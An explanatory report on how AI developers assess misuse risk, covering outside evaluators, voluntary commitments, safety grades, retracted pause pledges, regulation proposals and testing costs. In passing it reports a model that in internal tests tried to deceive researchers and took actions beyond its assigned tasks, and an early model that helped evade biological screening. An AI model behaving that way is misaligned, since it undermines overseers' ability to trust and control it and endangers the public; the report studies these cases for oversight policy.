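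Preparing for outside review can also help a developer find incidents it missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling test records for METR in August when they found a set that their own search for break-ins had missed. That set contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

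*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts free access and computing from developers, but it refuses payment for its assessments, and its reviews do not suggest that developers have captured it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a report is inadequate but can't make Anthropic write a better one or delay a model.

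### Reasons for secrecy and ways round them

Anthropic says it redacts text from its risk reports when publishing it would make misuse easier, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Developers also keep test questions private because later models may learn the answers in training. They worry that an evaluator with deep access could leak the model's design or use an unprotected version for an attack.

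Most of these concerns have workable answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave hazardous details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question, with dangerous parts blacked out, and keeping the rest private. To protect the model, the developer can have evaluators work through its own servers, on temporary accounts that log their activity, and read sensitive documents on its premises. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries use such methods routinely. These methods take staff time, which a developer can reduce by appointing one person to deal with the evaluators.

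Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because the developer loses something by sharing them and also gains from hiding bad news. Anthropic shows some outside reviewers the unredacted text and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. Under its terms for the November assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

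Misuse results should need far less commercial secrecy than figures on research speed, which might reveal how the developer trained the model. A virology score reveals almost nothing about that. Readers should therefore be suspicious when a developer cites commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold misuse results, and should look for a reviewer who has seen them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff tell them, and the limits of that information are less clear. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training. Constantin reported that the company was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, but had not set terms of access.

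On 9 October, 17 days later, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

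The accounts are partly compatible, since someone could break a rule on sensitive information while doing what the job required. Either way, OpenAI employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, and an evaluator who hears only what is safe to say will miss things. Before the review begins, a developer that wants a real check should agree in writing with its staff and the evaluator on what staff may share and who settles disputes about it.

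## Whether developers keep voluntary commitments

An outside evaluator can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but usually only the developer can decide to hold the model back. A misuse study therefore protects the public only if the developer acts on a bad result, even when that is expensive. Most large developers have promised to do so in some form.

### Who pays for waiting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects a new model to earn $100 million a month. It learns from its study that one more month of work on safeguards would prevent $300 million in damage from misuse. If the developer would bear 10% of that damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, waiting would save it $30 million but cost it $100 million. A company that considers only its own finances will release the model now and leave other people to bear the remaining $270 million. Waiting pays only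 if the company would bear more than a third of the damage.

Competition makes waiting even less attractive. If a rival will release an equally capable and poorly protected model in two weeks, malicious users can switch to it, so a month's delay prevents only about half the damage. The developer then saves $15 million instead of $30 million, and it loses more because paying customers can switch too.

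The same incentive affects the study. A bad result would cost the developer $100 million and a reassuring one nothing. Weak testing usually makes a model look safer, so managers have a reason to refuse their testers another two weeks or a larger token budget, and they can get a reassuring result without anyone falsifying anything.

There is still a good case for self-regulation. Developers know their models best, can test them before anyone else, and can add a filter in days, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. Wang, Huang and colleagues add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals beyond reducing their legal risk.

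A reputation for caution can also help a developer recruit. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the timing of one important case fits it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

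Reputation gives companies less reason to keep their commitments when the public does not distinguish between them. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves. If a disaster with one model made people distrust all AI companies, the careless developer would bear only part of the damage. This is one reason fear of the law matters. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation.

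### Scores on the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous uses, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on safety, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

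Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

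The results that matter most for misuse were worse than the average. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing had covered every area of risk named in the commitment, which included biological weapons and hacking. Eleven companies published nothing that earned a point for protecting their weights. The average for that commitment was 17%, according to the study's abstract. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports are consistent only with 17%.)

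These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some scores were too generous, because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labelling synthetic audio and images. The commitments were also loosely worded. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could sign it without having to do anything.

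Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it without signing. The scores are therefore weak evidence about conduct, but they show that most signatories published too little for the public to check their promises.

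### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent behaviour. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The best overall grade was a C+.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
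| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Most of its money comes from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Its staff collected the evidence and chose the seven graders, who are academics and policy specialists. Several of the graders, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are well known for warning about extreme risks.

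Two of the indicators favour companies that cooperate or agree with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If every indicator within an area counted equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade. A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot reconstruct the result, because the graders chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential. The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades, since a strict grader would be strict with everyone.

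The written findings are more useful than the grades for judging whether a study can affect a release. Four of the nine companies had published no safety framework, though DeepSeek has since published its policy. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. xAI had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release. The graders also found that none of the companies had run a controlled trial with people on the flagship models in the index, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

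### Promises to pause

The graders' most serious finding about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One grader thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

The clearest pledge was Anthropic's original promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic gave three main reasons for abandoning it in February 2026. Its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections, since RAND considered RAND's highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". An executive also told TIME that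 unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In its current policy, in force since July, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

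Most likely, several companies will be close together and at least one will be careless. Neither promise applies in that case, and Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Amodei observes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be clearly ahead, and a single careless company is enough to cancel the second promise. These conditions matter more now that Anthropic says it has met its threshold for accelerated AI progress.

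Anthropic has retreated less on misuse. Whatever its rivals do, it still plans to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the filters and security controls it introduced in 2025. It says the old policy pushed it to develop those filters, so the pledge had some effect before the company withdrew it.

Changing a promise publicly in advance is more honest than breaking it quietly later. But Anthropic gave up its promise before finding out whether it would keep it, since its policy states that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen". The Future of Life Institute reports Russell's view that developers now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This is harsher than the text of Anthropic's policy, which leaves the company free to pause or carry on, but outsiders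 can no longer predict which it will do.

Anthropic has kept some of its softer promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It judged that it had met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Meeting it took research and staff time but did not require the company to delay a product, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would give up revenue to keep a promise.

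### Models that developers held back

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned the release for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

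OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement, in a year when its rivals were releasing models quickly. This is the best recent evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release. But the tests found a problem with what the model did on its own, rather than with misuse, and that problem would have bothered paying customers as well as endangering the public. A company has more reason to withdraw a model for disobeying its users than for helping malicious ones.

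The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Outsiders do not know what result would have been good enough for GPT-6.1, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.2.

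Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These differ because a company can delay training its next model while still selling one it has already trained. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve its security and the models' alignment, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

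Amodei also said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, so it is evidence that Anthropic will accept a delay, but not that a bad test result will cause one. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public is better evidence of the latter, because it followed from specific results on hacking.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that people in AI safety who had once been the company's closest allies were increasingly criticizing it, so it had a reputation to repair. The rise in the share price counts against the assumption that investors always punish a delay, but one day's trading cannot show why they bought the shares, especially as the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks.

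### A precedent from the chemical industry

Chemical companies made similar promises in the 1980s. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. The industry's American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices, but they set their own targets for reducing pollution and assessed their own progress each year in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

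The best-known test of the programme is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It used the emissions data that American factories must report by law, covering 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry, so that large plants would not look worse just because of their size.

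Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members, and membership did not make them improve faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They therefore found no benefit to members' emissions, but their results do not reliably show that the programme did harm.

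Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The comparison with non-members matters because anyone who looked only at members' progress might have credited the programme for it. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it, whose improvement sped up after 1990. They did not measure accidents or worker safety, where members may have done better.

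King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose safety institute appears to have reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the federal regulator and did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. There were also few nuclear companies, and they competed less with each other. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company and have some power to punish it.

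Responsible Care later changed in this direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme replied that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

The lesson carries over to AI in several respects, because AI companies also share a reputation, set many of their own targets and largely judge their own progress. But Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters, whereas members of the Frontier Model Forum, AI's closest equivalent to the chemical association, scored higher on the White House commitments than the other signatories, averaging 74% against 41%. Those scores measure disclosure, so the gap may only show that larger companies publish more.

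The leading AI developers are few, like the nuclear companies, which should make it easier to put pressure on a careless one. But they compete fiercely, so each has more to lose by waiting. They are also much harder to check. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law required every large plant to report the same emissions in the same way, whether or not it belonged to the programme. There is no comparable record of attempted misuse, successful attacks or test results for AI models, so a voluntary programme could achieve nothing for longer before anyone noticed.

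### How voluntary testing is in the United States

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that acts somewhat like a regulator, direct access to their models to assess risks. Wang and colleagues found no other signatory of the White House commitments that had shown it shared such information with the government.

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But an export-control order the same month made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public with safeguards only days before. The Commerce Department cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis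 describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The suspension lasted 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. A suspension of that length would cost the developer in the earlier example about $63 million. If the developer expected one whenever it released a model too early, its total loss from an early release, including its $30 million share of the damage, would be about $93 million, nearly as much as it would lose by waiting. The threat of suspension works only if the government can recognise a dangerous release and companies can tell in advance what would prompt one.

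In November the Trump administration was still refusing to publish information about its AI testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so companies and the public know little about it. A government that can stop a release without explaining its standard may stop the wrong one or use the power for political ends. Other developers also can't learn from its decisions what an adequate misuse study looks like.

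The White House has encouraged the industry to supervise itself. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the agreement legal force. Unless it does, the accord, like the 2023 commitments, will not be legally binding.

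### Proposals for compulsory review

Some heads of AI companies now argue that they cannot solve this problem themselves. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements.

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they sell.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models and audit the developers.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with about as much access as an employee.
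4. The law would limit how fast models can help build their successors. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may do so.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The proposal's second and fifth elements matter most for misuse studies. A developer can currently hire its own evaluators and disregard what they find, and the proposal would restrict both. In the worked example, a rival could no longer gain customers by skipping the extra month, because the law would hold it to the same standard.

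Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, Semafor reported. He has said he would support a pause, and he backed Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed such calls in July, it found that all of them depended on many companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time. None specified what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. Amodei's proposal addresses some of these gaps for the United States, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a small first step taken without waiting for others, but neither binds Chinese developers.

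David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic could afford licensed testers and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's most valuable products. Legislators can test the objection by checking whether the thresholds apply to everyone who trains a model or to dangerous abilities, which would burden the leading companies most.

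A more difficult objection is that a law that blocks models at a threshold would rely on the same uncertain test results that contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge. A company with billions of dollars at stake would contest every doubtful result in court. The law would therefore have to assign the burden of proof. Uncertain results would delay a release if the developer had to show that the model was safe, but would allow it if the government had to show that the model was dangerous.

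The industry could also set up its own reviewer without waiting for a law. Anthropic suggests that, for now, standards bodies or auditors could judge companies' safety arguments under voluntary arrangements. The American film industry offers a precedent, since its trade association leaves film ratings to an independent board. Such a body could start sooner than a regulator and draw on the companies' technical knowledge, but it would be weak at enforcement. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far members of an industry can punish each other, and a company that dislikes a verdict can leave. The body would have much more influence if, like the nuclear institute, it could report a dangerous model to a government able to stop the release.

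## What a study costs and what small institutions do now

If the law made misuse studies compulsory, every developer would have to pay for one. The main costs are computing, test design, specialist staff, human participants, secure facilities and delay. Developers seldom publish what they spend, so most known prices come from other sources. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the prices of running tests. The article is from the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes shared test results. METR (2026) gives the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates what an enlarged US government testing centre would need.

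| Cost | Example | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | One agent on PaperBench, once | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Computing | Nine models on nine agent benchmarks | About $40,000, or $320,000 with eight runs of each | Hugging Face |
| Test design | Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million | METR |
| Test design | LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions | $2.9 million | METR |
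| Human participants | Laboratory trial with 153 people | $1.9 million | METR |
| Specialist staff | The same trial | Four people for over a year | METR |
| Secure facilities, with their staff | An enlarged US testing centre | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | Federation of American Scientists |
| Delay | The same trial | Eight weeks in the laboratory | METR |

### Running the tests

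PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper costs about $400 for the agent's attempt and $66 for a second model to grade it, plus a small sum for a rented processor. These prices are for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a model as good as o1 should cost far less to run by now. Cottier (*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, 2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold each year. But developers test their newest models, which perform better with more computing, so the cost of a thorough study may not fall. Cottier estimated that cost at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

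The $40,000 covered a public leaderboard of nine models. A developer testing one model would pay about a ninth of that on average, or $4,400, and about $36,000 to run every test eight times. Costs vary widely, though. One run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the model and the software around it. Spending more did not reliably raise scores. On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

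Repeated runs matter because a single run is a poor guide to an agent's performance. On one test, agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed on all eight runs. The 25% matters to a company that wants a dependable assistant, but an attacker needs only one success in eight runs, and the chance of that is at least 60%.

Developers can make question sets much cheaper. With 100 well-chosen questions, they can estimate a model's score on a set of 14,000 to within about 2%. They can shrink agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, by keeping just the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts completed. That preserves the ranking of the models, but it is a bad way to save money on a misuse study because it drops the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a new danger.

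Nearly all these prices are for tests of ordinary abilities such as programming, browsing and customer service. A misuse study needs a similar amount of computing. An attempt costs roughly $10 at AISI's generous token limit, so ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks would cost about $10,000. But a misuse study also needs dangerous tasks that are not public, experts who can judge the answers, a sealed test environment and a version of the model without its safeguards.

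A misuse study of an open-weight model should also include an attempt to make the model more dangerous. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this for gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, where the model could browse the web, and in hacking, where it trained on capture-the-flag exercises. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "high" threshold. Few small institutions could copy this, since it takes a collection of dangerous tasks and people who know how to train a model on them.

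The cheapest studies address an easier question, which is whether a model refuses. For *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras had software write 250 prompts on ten subjects, sent them to 20 commercial models and had another model mark the answers. The models gave safe answers between 52.4% and 86.2% of the time. Contreras was demonstrating a commercial product, but a small group could plainly use the same method. However, a refusal test is of little use for assessing an open-weight model, because anyone can remove its refusal training.

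### Staff, participants and laboratories

A good question set costs money to write, but other developers can then use it for little more than the cost of running it. However, METR notes that models beat most such sets within months, so the yearly cost of keeping good ones is closer to that of human trials than it first appears.

METR argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially people who can organise them, rather than a shortage of money. The four staff had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethical approval and recruit the participants. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that an independent committee approved the biosafety arrangements, and that safety officers watched participants throughout, in laboratories at the two lowest biosafety levels. A university biology department may already have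 most of the necessary staff, committees and laboratories, but a small software company has none of them.

The $1.9 million comes to about $12,400 per participant. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% would take about 870 participants, which would cost nearly $11 million at that average. The real figure would be lower because part of the cost is fixed, but most institutions, large or small, still could not afford a trial big enough to reassure anyone about small effects.

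Some human studies are smaller. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) included 10 people without a scientific background, who answered written questions over two months, and 47 with programming experience, most of whom did one computer task each. A study without a laboratory can't show whether people could do the physical work. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to put new DNA into bacteria. The researchers warn in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that even studies like this are hard to do well and can take months.

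The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute gives an idea of what a permanent testing staff costs. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and the government announced another £120 million for it in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money pays for research and for tests of many companies' models, so it is not the price of one study.

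The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received up to $10 million for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. Legislators have considered figures that differ by a factor of five, so a university group can hardly be expected to know what to budget for adequate testing.

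### Delay

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of a recent outside study in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio found that an early version, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Three weeks was long enough to change the model, and the study may not have delayed the launch if OpenAI was using the time to prepare anyway.

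A human trial takes longer than three weeks. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running. For the hypothetical company expecting to earn $100 million a month from its model, waiting eight weeks would cost about $184 million, nearly a hundred times the price of the trial. A university group that gives its model away loses no sales by waiting, although a rival may publish first or a student may graduate. Large companies can easily afford tests but lose a great deal by waiting, while small institutions usually lose little by waiting but can't easily afford tests.

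METR proposes to avoid the delay by running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and tightening safeguards if a trial finds a danger. METR acknowledges that this works only if the developer can still reverse its decisions. The approach suits hosted models much better than the open weights that small institutions often publish.

### Lack of means and lack of will

A developer may publish no misuse study because it can't afford one, because its model hardly needs one, or because it doesn't want to. These reasons are easy to confuse.

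Many small institutions have weak models. In a typical case, a university group fine-tunes ESM-2, a public protein model, to predict what a protein does. Epoch AI counted 58 models built on ESM-2 among those released since September 2024. A full misuse study would be a waste of money for most of these models. The group could write a few paragraphs on what its version can do that ESM-2 and existing tools can't, and stop there if those new capabilities are harmless.

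Small institutions can also have strong models, especially in specialised fields. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and is one of the largest models in biology. Arc assessed its risks, tested it before release and left certain viral sequences out of its training data. RFdiffusion3, a protein-design model from the University of Washington, is also near the front of its field. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that it is about ten times as fast as its predecessor and that the university released it as open-source software. Epoch AI thinks progress in such models depends more on data than on computing power, so neither a model's size nor its developer's budget is a good guide to how dangerous it is. Lack of means matters most here, because a small institution could build a dangerous model without having the staff to discover the danger.

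Alibaba Cloud is the clearest current example of a large company that appears to do little. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F for risk assessment in 2026, and its parent is one of China's largest technology companies. The institute graded published evidence, so Alibaba may have tested more than it disclosed, but it can't plausibly blame the cost. (Mistral and DeepSeek, which also got an F, are much smaller companies, though both can afford to train strong models.)

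A rough way to tell these cases apart is to compare the price of a study with the price of training. Hugging Face's article puts the training of a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million. Even the $320,000 sweep would add less than 1% to that, and a human trial 2% to 4%. A developer with that budget can afford a study, so publishing none is a choice. The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 took about $50,000 of donated computing, so the $40,000 sweep would have added about 80% to the cost.

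### EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy co-founded, published the weights of a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022 and explained its decision at some length. Black, Biderman and colleagues, including Leahy, called the risk of release "acceptable" in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), partly because the most aggressive developers already had stronger models.

This argument was about the risk that the release would speed up research on more capable models. Companies with better models would learn little from this one, and they already knew the most important fact, that larger models work better. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the marginal risk of misuse, because criminals could not download the stronger models. GPT-3, for example, was available only through OpenAI's servers.

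The natural baseline for misuse was the best model people could already download. Black and colleagues believed theirs was the largest of its kind with public weights. It did better than FairSeq's 13-billion-parameter model, which was already public, on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and about the same on six. The release therefore gave malicious users some new capability, though probably not much.

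Black and colleagues argued that withholding a model's weights is not enough to prevent misuse, and that governments and companies rich enough to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than a random individual. That may be true, but it doesn't reduce the harm fraudsters could do. Their better argument was that outside researchers need access to large models to study their flaws, and they could point to several papers that had depended on earlier open releases. They said a thorough analysis was beyond the scope of their paper, and that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". Later developers who cite the paper as a general licence to publish omit this qualification.

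None of EleutherAI's tests measured misuse, and money limited even the ordinary ones. The group designed the model partly to be good at programming, but it underestimated the difficulty and cost of programming tests and skipped them. It therefore published the weights without measuring the ability most relevant to hacking, although it had 96 high-end processors for training. This probably did no harm in 2022, because the model was weak, but a group that budgets for training and not for testing will make the same omission with a stronger model.

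### Safeguards in biology models

Epoch AI's survey is the broadest evidence on what small developers do. It covers 1,196 biology models, most of them from universities. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguards. Among models other than large language models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Developers had documented a risk assessment for 2.5% of all the models, or about 30. Leading language models made up 60% of those, so only about 12 other models had one.

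Epoch AI used language models to read the papers. Its staff fully reviewed only 72 entries, though they checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. Those checks removed false reports but couldn't catch safeguards that the language models missed or that developers never wrote down, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

Epoch AI did not judge how dangerous each model was, so its survey doesn't show how many of these models needed safeguards. If 5% of the roughly 1,170 that are not large language models could really help someone do serious harm, that would be about 59 models, and the 17 with safeguards could cover at most 29% of them. If only 1% were that dangerous, there would be about 12, and the 17 could cover them all.

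Nearly half the models design proteins or small molecules, mostly for purposes such as finding drugs, though they could in principle be used to design a toxin. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads, and that group deserves the closest attention. Teran reported in spring 2026 that general biology models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations, particularly in cases unlike their training data. That suggests most of the models could do without safeguards for now. But Teran's experts also complained that the field has never agreed on which abilities would be too dangerous, so two careful people could reach very different counts of how many models on the same list need safeguards.

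Safeguards would also be hard to apply. Filters on requests and answers work only when the developer hosts the model, and developers offered only 3.8% of the models solely through an API. For the rest, the main options are further training for safety or leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data, as Arc did with Evo 2. Those measures still apply when someone downloads the weights, but anyone with the missing data can restore the ability by fine-tuning the model.

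The shortage of assessments is therefore more worrying than the shortage of safeguards. Many of these models probably need no protection, but their developers can't know that without considering the question, and only 3% documented either an assessment or a test. A developer can write a page of reasoning about what a model adds to existing tools in a few hours, so lack of money is a poor excuse, and a likelier explanation is that nobody asked for assessments.

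### Recent open-weight language models

Some newer companies publish their reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in the summer of 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company assessed Inkling. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, then chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports. It stages releases to give defenders time. The second question is useful because it makes the developer consider whether anyone could repair the damage after a release it can't undo.

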